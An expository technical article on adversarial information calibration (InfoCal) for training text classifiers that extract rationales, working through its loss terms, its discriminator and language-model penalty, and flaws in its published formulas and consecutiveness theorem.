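# Adversarial information calibration and the faithfulness of extracted rationales

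## Extractive rationales and the models that produce them

An extractive rationale is the subset of an input's words that a text classifier presents as the basis of its prediction. A classifier that produces rationales highlights these words alongside its label, and people can use them to judge whether to trust the label. Adversarial information calibration, or InfoCal, is a method for training such classifiers. Sha, Camburu and Lukasiewicz introduced it in *Learning from the Best* (2021) and extended it in *Rationalizing Predictions by Adversarial Information Calibration* (2023). InfoCal trains the classifier alongside a second model, which reads the full text and guides the classifier. The classifier follows an older design, in which one module chooses words and another predicts the label from those words alone.

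Sha and colleagues illustrate the idea with a criminal case in which the classifier has to name the crime. The defendant, Zhang, lives in the dormitory of an electric company. When the victim leaves the dormitory, Zhang steals a VIVO X9 mobile phone worth RMB 2,198 from a black bag on the balcony and puts it down near the entrance to the room. Most of the description has no bearing on the charge, because details like the balcony and the colour of the bag could appear in almost any case. A good rationale for the label "theft" should contain the relevant words, "he stole a VIVO X9". When the predicting module receives the passage that a person marked as the rationale, it gives theft a probability of 0.99.

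In work on large language models, "rationale" often means an explanation that the model writes in its own sentences. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) use the word this way in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, which studies language models that act as judges by ranking two summaries and then justifying the ranking in free text. A written explanation can include considerations that appear nowhere in the input, whereas an extractive rationale can only select text from the input. For example, it can select "he stole", but it cannot add that taking another person's phone counts as theft.

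Importance scores are closely related to extractive rationales. Methods such as LIME and SHAP take a trained classifier and estimate how much each word contributed to one of its predictions. LIME perturbs the input and fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour around it. Luo, Ivison and colleagues (2021), in *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing*, call these methods post-hoc and contrast them with in-built ones, which are part of the model itself. Post-hoc methods generally do not affect the classifier's performance, because they are applied after training. But the classifier had access to every word, and the scores only estimate how it used them. In a classifier with an in-built rationale, the module that makes the prediction receives only the selected words, which is the main attraction of the design. This does not guarantee that the rationale is faithful,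 meaning that it reflects what the prediction depended on, because the module that selected the words read the whole input.

### The selector-predictor model

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) devised the basic model in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*. Brinner and Zarrieß (2025) credit them with the first version for text in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*. Lei and colleagues called the two modules the generator and the encoder. Later papers mostly call them the selector and the predictor. Those names are clearer here because InfoCal uses "generator" in a different sense.

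The selector is a neural network that reads the text in both directions and assigns each word $x_i$ a probability $p_i$ of belonging to the rationale. The model then samples a mask value $z_i$ for each word, which is 1 with probability $p_i$ and 0 otherwise. Multiplying each word's vector by its mask value keeps the vectors of selected words and sets the rest to zero. The predictor outputs a label from this masked text. In the simplest version, the draws are independent given the text. Lei and colleagues also built a recurrent version where each draw depends on the earlier ones, which lets the selector pick out phrases and avoid choosing the same word twice.

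Nobody tells the model which words are right. The training data consist of texts and labels, and the selection has to emerge from a cost that Lei and colleagues wrote for each mask:

$$\text{cost}(z,x,y)=\lVert \text{pred}(z,x)-y\rVert^2+\lambda_1\sum_i z_i+\lambda_2\sum_i |z_i-z_{i-1}|$$

The squared error measures how far the prediction from the masked text is from the true label, which in their main experiment was a set of numerical ratings. The term with $\lambda_1$ penalizes every selected word. Without such a penalty, nothing prevents the selector from keeping the whole input, which would make the model an ordinary classifier. The term with $\lambda_2$ penalizes every switch between selected and unselected words, which favours phrases over scattered words.

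The theft case shows how much the $\lambda_2$ term matters. Selecting "he stole a VIVO X9" from the middle of the description incurs a penalty of $5\lambda_1+2\lambda_2$, for five words, one switch into the phrase and one out of it. Selecting five isolated words incurs $5\lambda_1+10\lambda_2$. Lei and colleagues set $\lambda_2$ to twice $\lambda_1$ when they evaluated rationales on reviews, and at that setting the penalty for the isolated words is almost three times the penalty for the phrase.

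They tested the model on reviews from the website BeerAdvocate, whose users rate aspects of a beer such as appearance, smell and palate, and also describe it in words. In 994 reviews, human annotators had marked which sentences discuss which aspect. When the model selected about 14% of the words for appearance, 96.3% of the selected words fell inside the sentences marked for that aspect. A baseline that picked the words with the highest attention weights reached 80.6%, and a linear classifier over single words and word pairs reached 38.3%. Palate was harder, at 80.2% for the selector-predictor model. These precision figures are good, but the measure is fairly loose. Because the annotations cover whole sentences, a selected word counts as correct if it is in a sentence about the right aspect, whether or not it carries the opinion. Precision also does not fall when the selector leaves out a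 relevant word, which is the error that matters in the theft case.

### Training through a sampled mask

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which computes how the loss would respond to a tiny change in each parameter, then moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss. Sampling the mask breaks this computation. Suppose the selector gives "stole" a probability of 0.50 and the draw comes out 0. Raising the probability to 0.51 will almost certainly leave the draw at 0, so the masked text, the prediction and the loss stay the same. The measured effect is zero, even though a higher probability for "stole" would lower the loss on average.

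Averaging the loss over all possible masks would avoid the problem, because that average changes smoothly with the probabilities. But a text of $n$ words has $2^n$ masks, and the beer reviews average about 145 words, so a typical review has more than $10^{43}$ masks.

Lei and colleagues used REINFORCE, a general algorithm for learning from sampled choices. It rests on the identity $\nabla p = p\,\nabla\log p$, which turns the gradient of the average cost into another average:

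$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{z}[\text{cost}(z)]=\sum_z \text{cost}(z)\,\nabla_\theta\, p(z\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\text{cost}(z)\,\nabla_\theta \log p(z\mid x)\big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the selector's parameters. The training procedure samples a few masks, computes the cost of each and averages the bracketed expression, without differentiating the cost with respect to the mask. Because the cost is never negative, each step lowers the probability of every sampled mask. It lowers the probability of high-cost masks most, so low-cost masks gain relative to them. The estimate is correct on average but noisy. Lei and colleagues suggested adding variance-reduction techniques for stability, and Brinner and Zarrieß list instability and slow convergence among the persistent problems of models trained this way.

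Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, replaced the coin toss with a random variable that gradients can pass through. They started from the Kumaraswamy distribution, a family of distributions over the numbers between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two parameters, $a$ and $b$. The selector outputs an $a$ and a $b$ for each word, and the mask value comes from the following steps:

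1. Draw $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1, and compute $k=\big(1-(1-u)^{1/b}\big)^{1/a}$.
2. Stretch the result to a slightly wider interval, $t=l+(r-l)k$, with $l$ below 0 and $r$ above 1.
3. Clip it back, $h=\min(1,\max(0,t))$.

All the randomness comes from $u$, which does not depend on the selector. Given $u$, the mask value is a deterministic function of $a$ and $b$, differentiable except at two points that the draw hits with probability zero. Clipping makes the mask behave like a selection because it sets stretched values below 0 to exactly 0 and those above 1 to exactly 1. With $a=b=0.5$ and a stretch from $-0.1$ to $1.1$, a word's mask value is exactly 0 about 16% of the time, exactly 1 about 21% of the time, and between 0 and 1 otherwise. Bastings and colleagues named the clipped distribution HardKuma.

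HardKuma gives a closed formula for the probability of an exact 0, and therefore for the expected number of selected words. Training can then aim for a chosen selection rate by adjusting the length penalty as it goes. On the beer reviews, at the same selection rates, HardKuma raised precision over a reimplementation of Lei and colleagues' model from 94.8% to 98.1% for appearance and from 80.5% to 89.8% for palate. Bastings and colleagues also tested five-way sentiment classification of sentences. With around 40% of the text selected, HardKuma reached a test accuracy of 45.84%, against 42.22% for the REINFORCE model and 47.4% for a model given the full text. At least on that task, then, much of the REINFORCE model's loss in accuracy came from how it was trained rather than from having to use a rationale.

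InfoCal uses a different substitute for the coin toss, the Gumbel-softmax. For each of the options in a choice it draws a noise value $g=-\log(-\log u)$, with $u$ again uniform between 0 and 1, and adds it to the logarithm of that option's probability. A softmax then turns the sums into mask values. Sha and colleagues do not spell out which options their formula normalises over, but the rest of their method treats each word as a separate yes-or-no choice, and for such a choice it comes to

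$$m_i=\frac{\exp\big((\log p_i+g_i)/\tau\big)}{\exp\big((\log p_i+g_i)/\tau\big)+\exp\big((\log(1-p_i)+g'_i)/\tau\big)}$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how close $m_i$ comes to 0 or 1. Take a word with $p_i=0.6$ and suppose that the two noise values are equal. At $\tau=1$ the mask value is 0.6, and at $\tau=0.1$ it is about 0.98. Lower temperatures therefore bring the mask closer to a real selection, but the plain Gumbel-softmax never quite reaches 0 or 1, so the predictor always receives a little information about the words that the selector rejected. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020) describes a remedy, the Hard Concrete distribution, which applies the same stretching and clipping as HardKuma to the two-way Gumbel-softmax. *Deriving Machine Attention from Human Rationales* (2018) reports using the Gumbel-softmax as a drop-in replacement when training Lei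 and colleagues' older model, to get fast and stable convergence.

### What the label loss rewards

For a task with discrete labels, such as naming a crime, the usual loss is cross-entropy. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the predictor gives to the correct label, averaged over the training examples:

$$L_{sp}=-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log q\big(y^{(k)}\mid z^{(k)}\big)$$

Here $K$ is the number of examples, $z^{(k)}$ is the rationale from example $k$, and $q$ is the predictor's output. A probability of 0.99 for the right crime contributes a loss of 0.01 and a probability of 0.64 contributes 0.45, in natural logarithms. (Strictly, the loss of the whole model depends on the label's probability averaged over masks. Training takes the logarithm for each sampled mask and averages afterwards, which gives an upper bound on that loss.)

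Minimising this loss also pushes the selector toward informative words, in a precise sense. The mutual information between a rationale $Z$ and a label $Y$ measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other:

$$I(Z;Y)=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(y\mid z)}{p(y)}\right]=H(Y)-H(Y\mid Z)$$

$H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the label before anyone has read anything, and $H(Y\mid Z)$ is what remains after reading the rationale. On average over the data, the cross-entropy of any predictor equals $H(Y\mid Z)$ plus a second quantity, which measures how far the predictor's probabilities lie from the true ones and is never negative. It follows that

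$$I(Z;Y)\ \geq\ H(Y)-L_{sp}$$

The selector cannot change $H(Y)$, which depends only on how common each label is, so any reduction in the loss raises the lower bound on the mutual information between the rationales and the labels. If a dataset contained two crimes in equal numbers, $H(Y)$ would be 0.69 nats, and an average loss of 0.20 would guarantee mutual information of at least 0.49 nats.

Sha and colleagues state the connection more strongly, as an equivalence between minimising the loss and maximising the mutual information. Their proof drops the logarithm from the definition of mutual information and puts it back at the end, and the equivalence only holds exactly if the predictor makes the best possible use of every rationale, which it certainly doesn't early in training. But the bound is enough for practical purposes, and it explains why papers in this area describe the training goal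 as a maximum mutual information criterion, which selects the rationale that is most informative about the label. The criterion does not account for why the words are informative, so an accidental regularity in the data counts as much as real evidence.

InfoCal addresses a different problem, which is that the label loss conveys little about why a selection is bad. In the second half of the theft illustration, the selector picks other parts of the case description and misses "he stole a VIVO X9". The predictor then gives theft a probability of 0.64, compared with 0.99 for the human rationale, and the loss rises from 0.01 to 0.45. The higher loss shows that the selection was poor, but not that a verb and its object are missing. A selection that included the theft along with enough irrelevant detail to confuse the predictor could also have produced 0.64. Sha and colleagues argue that with so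 little information, training has to search a large space of possible selections and is less likely to find the best one.

This complaint is literally true of REINFORCE, which gives the selector one number for the whole mask. It is less true of HardKuma and the Gumbel-softmax, where the label loss produces a separate gradient for each word. But HardKuma's clipping step has a derivative of zero wherever it clips, so a word whose mask value is exactly 0 gets no gradient from the label loss on that draw, and the omitted words are the ones that need it. The Gumbel-softmax gives every word some gradient, which measures how letting in slightly more of that word would affect the current predictor. That predictor has trained mostly on the words selected so far, so it may not yet have learned how to use "stole".

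In favourable conditions, the selector can still learn to pick relevant words from the label loss. In Lei and colleagues' experiments on smell, a selector trained with REINFORCE on the ratings alone produced poor rationales for the first few passes through the data, then improved quickly to high precision. Their precision figures don't measure whether it had also stopped leaving out relevant words. InfoCal gives the selector a second source of information about omissions by comparing what the predictor extracts from the rationale with what the guiding model extracts from the full text.

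## How information calibration trains the selector

InfoCal trains the selector and predictor alongside three other networks. A guider reads the full text and predicts the same label. A discriminator compares the guider's internal representation with the predictor's, and a language model scores how well the selected words follow each other. Only the selector and predictor remain in use after training.

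### The guider's feature vector

The predictor does not go straight from the rationale to a label. It first condenses the masked text into a list of numbers, its feature vector $\tilde v$, and an output layer with weights $W$ and $b$ turns that vector into label probabilities:

$$q(y\mid z)=\text{softmax}(W\tilde v+b)$$

The guider has the same architecture as the predictor but its own weights, and it receives every word. For each entry of its feature vector it computes a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$, then draws the entry from the corresponding Gaussian distribution:

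$$v=\mu+\sigma u,\qquad u\sim\mathcal N(0,1)$$

As with HardKuma, gradients can pass through the sampling step, in this case to $\mu$ and $\sigma$. The guider learns to predict the label by minimizing its own loss, $L_{guide}$, the cross-entropy between $\text{softmax}(Wv+b)$ and the label.

The guider and the predictor share their output layer, so $W$ and $b$ are the same in both formulas. Sha and colleagues do not explain this choice, but the method probably needs it. If each model had its own output layer, the guider might place thefts in one region of the vector space and robberies in another, while the predictor did the reverse. Both models could be accurate, and a discriminator might find no difference between the two sets of vectors, even though the same region stood for different crimes in the two models. With a shared layer, a vector leads to the same label probabilities whichever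 model produced it, so this swap would ruin the predictions of at least one model.

### Limiting what the guider keeps

The guider's vectors are the target for the predictor's vectors, so the rationale has to supply whatever they contain. If they recorded the colour of the bag in the theft case, the selector would have a reason to select "black". Sha and colleagues therefore apply an information bottleneck, which penalises a representation for how much of the input it retains and sets this against how well it predicts the label. For the guider, with $X$ as the text and $V$ as the feature vector, the quantity to minimise is

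$$I(X;V)-I(V;Y)$$

Lowering $L_{guide}$ raises a lower bound on $I(V;Y)$, for the same reason that lowering $L_{sp}$ raises one for the rationale. The other term is harder to compute. It is the average of $\log\frac{p(v\mid x)}{p(v)}$, and $p(v)$ is the distribution of vectors over all texts taken together, which has no simple formula. The usual way round this is to substitute a fixed distribution $r(v)$. The substitution can only overestimate the mutual information, because

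$$\mathbb E\left[\log\frac{p(v\mid x)}{r(v)}\right]=I(X;V)+\mathbb E\left[\log\frac{p(v)}{r(v)}\right]$$

and the last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence of $p(v)$ from $r(v)$, is never negative. An upper bound that comes from substituting a distribution in this way is a variational bound.

InfoCal uses a standard normal distribution for $r$. For one entry of the vector, the logarithm on the left is then $-\log\sigma-\frac{(v-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}+\frac{v^2}{2}$. The average of $(v-\mu)^2$ is $\sigma^2$ and the average of $v^2$ is $\mu^2+\sigma^2$, so the penalty for that entry is

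$$L_{mi}=\tfrac12\left(\mu^2+\sigma^2-1-2\log\sigma\right)$$

(The appendix by Sha and colleagues reaches this formula by dropping a factor of $p(x)$, which does not justify the bound. The substitution above does.)

An entry with $\mu=0$ and $\sigma=1$ for every text is pure noise, so it carries no information and its penalty is zero. With $\mu=2$ and $\sigma=0.5$ for a particular text, the entry is easy to distinguish from noise and the penalty is 2.32 nats. With $\mu=0.2$ and $\sigma=0.98$, it is barely distinguishable from noise and the penalty is 0.02 nats.

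In the experiments on criminal cases, this penalty has a weight of 0.5, so each nat that the guider retains about a case adds at least 0.5 to the total loss. The smaller of the two legal datasets has 122 charges. If they were all equally common, identifying the charge would take 4.8 nats. Retaining that much would add at least 2.4 to the total loss through the penalty but reduce the label loss by 4.8, so it is worthwhile. A nat about the colour of the bag also adds at least 0.5, but it does not reduce the label loss unless the colour helps predict the charge. The bottleneck cannot distinguish a legally relevant detail from one that merely correlates with the charge in the training data.

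The printed formulas need a small repair because $\sigma$ comes from a plain linear layer, which can output negative numbers, and $\log\sigma$ has no real value when $\sigma$ is negative. An implementation has to keep $\sigma$ positive, for instance by having the network output $\log\sigma$.

### The price of a selected word

The rationale has a bottleneck of its own, which aims to minimise $I(X;Z)-I(Z;Y)$. The predictor's label loss covers the second term. For the first, the selector pays a penalty that compares each word's selection probability $p_i$ with a fixed prior probability $\pi$:

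$$L_{ib}=\sum_i\left[p_i\log\frac{p_i}{\pi}+(1-p_i)\log\frac{1-p_i}{1-\pi}\right]$$

For the beer reviews, Sha and colleagues set $\pi$ to 0.001. A word with selection probability 0.9 then costs

$$0.9\log\frac{0.9}{0.001}+0.1\log\frac{0.1}{0.999}=6.12-0.23=5.89\text{ nats}$$

while a word with selection probability 0.01 costs only 0.014 nats. Selecting a word is therefore about 400 times as expensive as more or less ruling it out.

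Multiplied out with $\pi=0.001$, the formula gives each word a penalty of about $6.91\,p_i$ minus the entropy of its yes-or-no choice. The entropy is the uncertainty about whether the selector will choose the word, and it is at most 0.69 nats, when $p_i$ is 0.5. So in the beer setting the bottleneck is close to the flat penalty per selected word that Lei and colleagues used, with a small reduction for words whose selection is uncertain.

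The weight on $L_{ib}$ in the beer experiments is 0.0003, which is still large enough to matter. In a 145-word review where the selector assigns 0.9 to 19 words, about 13% of the text, those words add 112 nats to $L_{ib}$ and therefore 0.034 to the total loss. The label loss for the beer reviews is a squared error on ratings between 0 and 1, so a rating error of 0.18, almost a whole star on the original five-star scale, would contribute the same amount.

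The prior is not a target for how much text to select. A rate of 0.001 would select about one word in every seven reviews, but the trained models select far more because the penalty has a small weight and the label loss outweighs it. *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction* (Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues, 2020) applies the same penalty to whole sentences but sets the prior to the share of the text wanted in the rationale.

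The penalty also departs from the theory behind it because it depends only on the mask. It limits how much the pattern of selected positions reveals about the text, but the rationale also contains the selected words. To bound all the information in the rationale, $L_{ib}$ would need another term for each word, equal to the word's selection probability times the number of nats needed to identify it. Paranjape and colleagues note an extreme case for their own version of the penalty, in which a mask of all ones is independent of the input, yet the rationale contains the entire input. They avoid this by keeping the prior below 0.5. InfoCal's priors, 0.001 for beer and 0.1 for criminal cases, have the same effect, so the penalty does keep rationales short, though it doesn't properly measure the information in them.

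A more awkward problem concerns the mask. The bottleneck treats each word as a separate yes-or-no choice, whereas the formula that Sha and colleagues print for sampling the mask is

$$m_i=\frac{\exp\big((\log p_i+g_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j\exp\big((\log p_j+g_j)/\tau\big)}$$

Here $p_i$ and $p_j$ are the selection probabilities of words, so on a literal reading the denominator sums over all the words in the text, and the mask values add up to one. This would suit a selector that had to choose a single word, but InfoCal is meant to choose several. In the review above, with equal noise values and $\tau=1$, each of the 19 favoured words would get a mask value of about 0.05, so the predictor would receive each at about 5% of its full weight. With unequal noise and a low temperature, a single word would get nearly all the weight.

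The binary version of the Gumbel-softmax avoids the contradiction. Paranjape and colleagues likewise use a separate sigmoid to give each sentence its own mask value. The discussion below assumes InfoCal's masks work this way.

### The discriminator

The guider now has a compressed feature vector for the full text, and the predictor has one for the rationale. Sha and colleagues reason that if the two vectors encode the same information, and the guider's contains just enough to predict the label, then the selector must have chosen just enough words. If the selector leaves out "he stole a VIVO X9", the predictor's vector should lack information that the guider's vector contains.

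The "calibration" in InfoCal's name refers to this matching of the two sets of vectors. In most of machine learning, the word is about confidence, and a calibrated classifier is right about 90% of the time when it assigns a probability of 0.9. InfoCal does not train for this, and matching the vectors would not guarantee it.

To produce the match, InfoCal borrows from generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces samples and another learns to distinguish them from real data. The discriminator $D$ receives a feature vector and outputs a number between 0 and 1, with 1 standing for the guider and 0 for the predictor. The selector and predictor together play the part of the generator. The printed losses are

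$$L_d=-\log D(v)+\log D(\tilde v),\qquad L_g=-\log D(\tilde v)$$

The discriminator trains on $L_d$, which falls when the discriminator gives high values to the guider's vectors and low values to the predictor's. The selector and predictor train on $L_g$, which falls as $D(\tilde v)$, the discriminator's value for the predictor's vector, rises. For example, $L_g$ is 2.30 when $D(\tilde v)$ is 0.1, and 0.69 when the discriminator can't tell the two kinds of vector apart and outputs 0.5.

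$L_g$ reaches the selector through the chain rule. Its effect on the mask value of word $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial L_g}{\partial m_i}=-\nabla_{\tilde v}\log D(\tilde v)\cdot\frac{\partial\tilde v}{\partial m_i}$$

The first factor is the direction that would make the predictor's vector look more like one of the guider's. The second is how the vector changes when the mask lets through slightly more of word $i$. If letting through more of "stole" moves the vector in the first direction, training raises the selection probability of "stole". The label loss has the same form, with $\log q(y\mid\tilde v)$ in place of $\log D(\tilde v)$, so the discriminator adds a second direction to the selector's training signal. That direction can involve features of the vector that barely affect the predicted label.

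The formula also shows a limit of calibration, since both losses depend on $\partial\tilde v/\partial m_i$, which the current predictor determines. If the predictor has rarely received "stole" and its vector hardly responds to the word, then neither loss does much to push the selector toward including it. Calibration adds information about where the vector should go, but the selector's training still depends on a predictor that has mostly trained on poor selections. Since $L_g$ also trains the predictor, the vectors can come to match because the predictor processes the same words differently, so it is unclear whether a match is evidence about the rationale.

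A second limit is that the discriminator receives one vector at a time, without the text it came from. It can learn to detect when the predictor's vectors are unusual compared with the guider's, but it cannot check whether the two vectors for Zhang's case agree. Suppose the poor selection, which gives theft a probability of 0.64, produces a vector halfway between the regions where the guider places thefts and robberies. Few of the guider's vectors lie there, so the discriminator gives it a low value, and $L_g$ pushes it toward one of the two regions. The discriminator would give it a higher value in either region, so the label loss has to move it to the theft region.

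A simpler penalty would have been the squared distance between $v$ and $\tilde v$ for the same text. It would compare the two models case by case and need no discriminator, but it would be stricter because the guider's vector contains random noise that the predictor cannot reproduce. Sha and colleagues did not include this option in their comparisons on the beer reviews. They contrast their method with two related ones. Distillation usually trains a small model to reproduce the output probabilities of a large one, whereas InfoCal works on the feature vectors one step earlier. INVASE, a feature-selection method by Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar, also trains a selector-predictor model beside a model that receives the full input, but it uses only the difference between their cross-entropy values. That difference is a single number, so it has the same weakness as the label loss.

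### A discriminator loss without a floor

The usual discriminator loss is $-\log D(v)-\log(1-D(\tilde v))$. Both terms are at least zero, so the loss is too. The printed $L_d$ instead has $+\log D(\tilde v)$ as its second term, which goes to minus infinity as $D(\tilde v)$ approaches zero.

If a discriminator gives 0.9 to a guider vector and 0.1 to a predictor vector, the usual loss is 0.21 and the printed loss is −2.20. If the output for the predictor vector then drops to 0.001, the usual loss falls only to 0.11, since the discriminator was already nearly right. The printed loss falls to −6.80 and would keep falling as the output shrank further.

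The two losses also weight examples differently. Suppose the discriminator's last step is a sigmoid, $D=1/(1+e^{-s})$. For a predictor vector, the derivative with respect to $s$ is $D$ under the usual loss and $1-D$ under the printed one. A vector that fools the discriminator, with $D=0.99$, therefore gets a gradient of 0.99 under the usual loss but only 0.01 under the printed one. For a vector that the discriminator already identifies correctly, with $D=0.01$, these values are swapped, so the printed loss gives the most weight to the vectors that least need correcting.

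The two losses also have different ideal outputs. Under the usual loss, the best output at any point in the vector space is the proportion of vectors there that come from the guider. If predictor vectors are three times as dense as guider vectors, the best output is 0.25. The printed loss is lowest when the output is 0 wherever predictor vectors are more common and 1 wherever guider vectors are. The output then shows which side of a boundary a vector is on, but it hardly changes on either side, so it gives very little information about which way to move the vector.

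In practice, updating the discriminator in small steps, alternating with the other networks, may keep it well away from these extremes. The formula may also be a misprint and the code may have used the usual loss, which would fit the prose description of a discriminator that outputs the labels 0 and 1. But the formula is the same in the 2021 and 2023 papers, so anyone who implements the method from the text should probably replace it.

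### Scoring phrases with a language model

Lei and colleagues' penalty on switches favours phrases, but it applies at the same rate everywhere. Sha and colleagues object that some neighbours belong together more than others, and give "He stole" and "the victim" as pairs worth keeping intact, in contrast to ". He" and ") in". They use a language model to tell such pairs apart:

$$L_{lm}=-\sum_i m_{i-1}\log p_{lm}(m_ix_i\mid x_{<i})$$

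Here $x_{<i}$ stands for all the words before word $i$, selected or not. The factor $m_{i-1}$ keeps the term for word $i$ only if the selector chose word $i-1$. Each selected word therefore adds a penalty for whatever follows it.

An ordinary language model cannot supply these probabilities. It assigns a probability to each word in its vocabulary and makes the probabilities add up to one, but $m_ix_i$ is a word's vector multiplied by a mask value, and a half-masked "stole" is not in any vocabulary. Sha and colleagues therefore use a model that scores one vector at a time:

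$$p_{lm}(m_ix_i\mid x_{<i})=\text{sigmoid}\big(m_i\,h_i^\top Me_i\big)$$

The vector $h_i$ summarises the preceding words, $e_i$ represents word $i$, and $M$ is a matrix that the model learns. If $m_i=0$, the expression in brackets is zero and the sigmoid gives exactly 0.5, whichever word the mask removes. So a selected word adds $-\log 0.5=0.69$ to the loss if the next word is not selected, and minus the logarithm of the next word's score if it is.

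If two adjacent words are selected in the middle of a text and the second has a score of 0.9, the first adds a penalty of $-\log 0.9=0.11$ for its successor. The second adds 0.69 because the word after it is masked, so the total is 0.80. If the two selected words are apart, each has a masked successor, and the total is 1.39. The five-word phrase "he stole a VIVO X9", with a score of 0.9 at each of the four joins, has a total penalty of 1.11, compared with 3.47 for five isolated words.

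The preference for phrases reverses when the next word scores below 0.5. At a score of 0.2, the penalty is 1.61 for including the word and 0.69 for leaving it out. The term therefore discourages the selector from continuing a phrase into a surprising word. This seems bad for rationales, because the informative words in a text are often words a reader could not have predicted, such as "VIVO" after "he stole a".

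How serious this is depends on what the scores mean, and they are not ordinary probabilities. The model learns them by negative sampling, in which it has to give high scores to words that really occur in a context and low scores to words drawn at random according to their frequency. In the standard form of this method, with one random word for every real one, the ideal score is

$$\frac{p(x_i\mid x_{<i})}{p(x_i\mid x_{<i})+p(x_i)}$$

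A word scores above 0.5 if it is more likely in its context than in text at large. If "VIVO" makes up one word in 100,000 overall but one in 1,000 after "he stole a", an ordinary language model would give it a probability of 0.001 there, for a loss of 6.9. Its ideal score under negative sampling is 0.99, for a loss of 0.01. The words that score low are mostly common ones in places where they are rarer than usual. If "the" makes up 5% of a text but has a 2% chance of appearing at a given point in a sentence, its ideal score there is 0.29. This scoring is probably close to what a rationale needs, but it doesn't fit all the examples that motivated the term. Sentences often begin with "He", so the word would tend to score well after a full stop, but ". He" was one of the pairs that the term was supposed to leave apart.

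The printed loss for the language model has the same problem as the discriminator loss. For random words it contains $+\log\text{sigmoid}(\cdot)$ where standard negative sampling has $-\log(1-\text{sigmoid}(\cdot))$, so the model can lower the loss without limit by driving the scores of random words toward zero. The ideal scores above apply only if the actual training used the standard form.

### The consecutiveness theorem

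Sha and colleagues also state a theorem, which they summarise as follows: for the same number of selected words, consecutive words get a lower $L_{lm}$. The theorem assumes that the mask values of selected words are close to 1, that those of omitted words are close to 0, and that the language model gives nearly the same probability to every omitted word. (The first assumption already rules out the literal reading of the mask formula, because several values close to 1 cannot sum to one.)

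The first of its two inequalities compares filling a gap inside a phrase with adding a word at the end. In the theft case, "he stole a VIVO X9 mobile phone" offers two ways to select five words. One selects the unbroken phrase "he stole a VIVO X9". The other skips "a" and continues to "mobile", which gives "he stole", a gap and "VIVO X9 mobile". The charges for "stole" and "X9" are the same in both. The remaining charges, with $c$ for the language model's scores, are:

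- unbroken phrase: $-\log c_{a}-\log c_{VIVO}+0.69$, where the last part is for leaving out "mobile";
- phrase with the gap: $0.69-\log c_{mobile}+0.69$, where the two constants are for leaving out "a" and "phone".

The unbroken phrase is cheaper only if

$$c_a\,c_{VIVO}>\tfrac12\,c_{mobile}$$

The theorem's assumptions don't guarantee this. Suppose "a" and "VIVO" each score 0.6 and "mobile" scores 0.9. The mask values are exactly 1 and 0 and every omitted word has a probability of exactly 0.5, so all the assumptions hold. But the unbroken phrase has a loss of 1.71, while the phrase with the gap has a loss of 1.49. The theorem is therefore false as stated. Its second inequality, which compares filling the gap with adding a word at the start of a phrase, fails in the same way.

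The error in the appendix is a wrong sign. The proof assumes that the scores of selected words exceed some number $\delta$, and one step then claims

$$-m'_k\log p(m_{k+1})+m_{k-1}\log p(m_k)\ \geq\ (1-3\epsilon)\,|\log\delta|$$

Here $m_{k-1}$ is close to 1 and $m'_k$ is close to 0. The term $p(m_k)$ is the score of word $k$ when the selector includes it, and $\epsilon$ is the small tolerance in the assumptions. In the example, where word $k$ is "a", the left side is $\log 0.6=-0.51$. With $\delta=0.5$ and a negligible $\epsilon$, the right side is $+0.69$. When the masks are exactly 0 and 1, the left side is the logarithm of a probability, which is never positive, so it cannot exceed a positive number.

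The result holds under an extra assumption. If "a" and "VIVO" both score above 0.71, their product exceeds one half, and the inequality holds whatever the score of "mobile". Sha and colleagues note in the proof that selected words should have large probabilities after language-model training, so they may have had a similar assumption in mind. The theorem then supports the narrower claim that $L_{lm}$ favours unbroken phrases when each word in them fits well according to the language model. The same condition makes the term more selective than a flat penalty on switches. The flaw in the proof does not mean that the term is useless, since both precision and recall fell on the beer reviews when Sha and colleagues removed it.

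### The total loss and the training loop

The selector, predictor and guider all train on one sum:

$$J=L_{sp}+\lambda_{ib}L_{ib}+L_{guide}+\lambda_{mi}L_{mi}+\lambda_gL_g+\lambda_{lm}L_{lm}$$

The table lists what each loss trains and the weights that worked best in Sha and colleagues' experiments. They found the four $\lambda$ values by searching a range for each.

| Loss | What it trains | Weight, beer reviews | Weight, criminal cases |
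|---|---|---|---|
| $L_{sp}$, label loss on the rationale | selector, predictor, shared output layer | 1 | 1 |
| $L_{ib}$, price of selected words | selector | 0.0003 | 0.05 |
| $L_{guide}$, label loss on the full text | guider, shared output layer | 1 | 1 |
| $L_{mi}$, limit on the guider's vector | guider | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| $L_g$, generator loss | selector, predictor | 1 | 1 |
| $L_{lm}$, language-model term | selector | 0.005 | 0.005 |
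| $L_d$, discriminator loss | discriminator | separate | separate |

The weights for the two tasks are not directly comparable. Beer ratings are numbers, so the beer task uses a sigmoid instead of a softmax in the output layer and squared error instead of cross-entropy. The penalty for a word also differs, because the prior is 0.1 for criminal cases. A word with selection probability 0.9 has a penalty of 1.76 nats there, or 0.088 after weighting, compared with 0.0018 for the beer reviews.

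$L_g$ does not depend on the guider's vector, so minimizing it never moves the guider toward the predictor. The guider influences $L_g$ only by supplying examples for the discriminator to learn from. The rationale can affect the guider only through the shared output layer, whose weights have to work for both models.

$L_g$ and $L_{mi}$ interact. Increasing the weight on $L_{mi}$ pushes the guider's vectors towards pure standard normal noise. At the extreme, the predictor could match them by producing noise-like vectors too, and the selector would learn nothing about which words it had missed. If the weight is too low, the guider's vectors can retain details like the colour of the bag, and training then encourages the selector to include them. The weight has to be tuned to a value between these extremes.

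Training starts from random weights, except that the language model trains beforehand and then stays fixed. For each batch of texts, the procedure then does the following:

1. It samples masks and guider vectors, and computes $J$ and $L_d$.
2. It updates the selector, predictor and guider to lower $J$.
3. It updates the discriminator to lower $L_d$.

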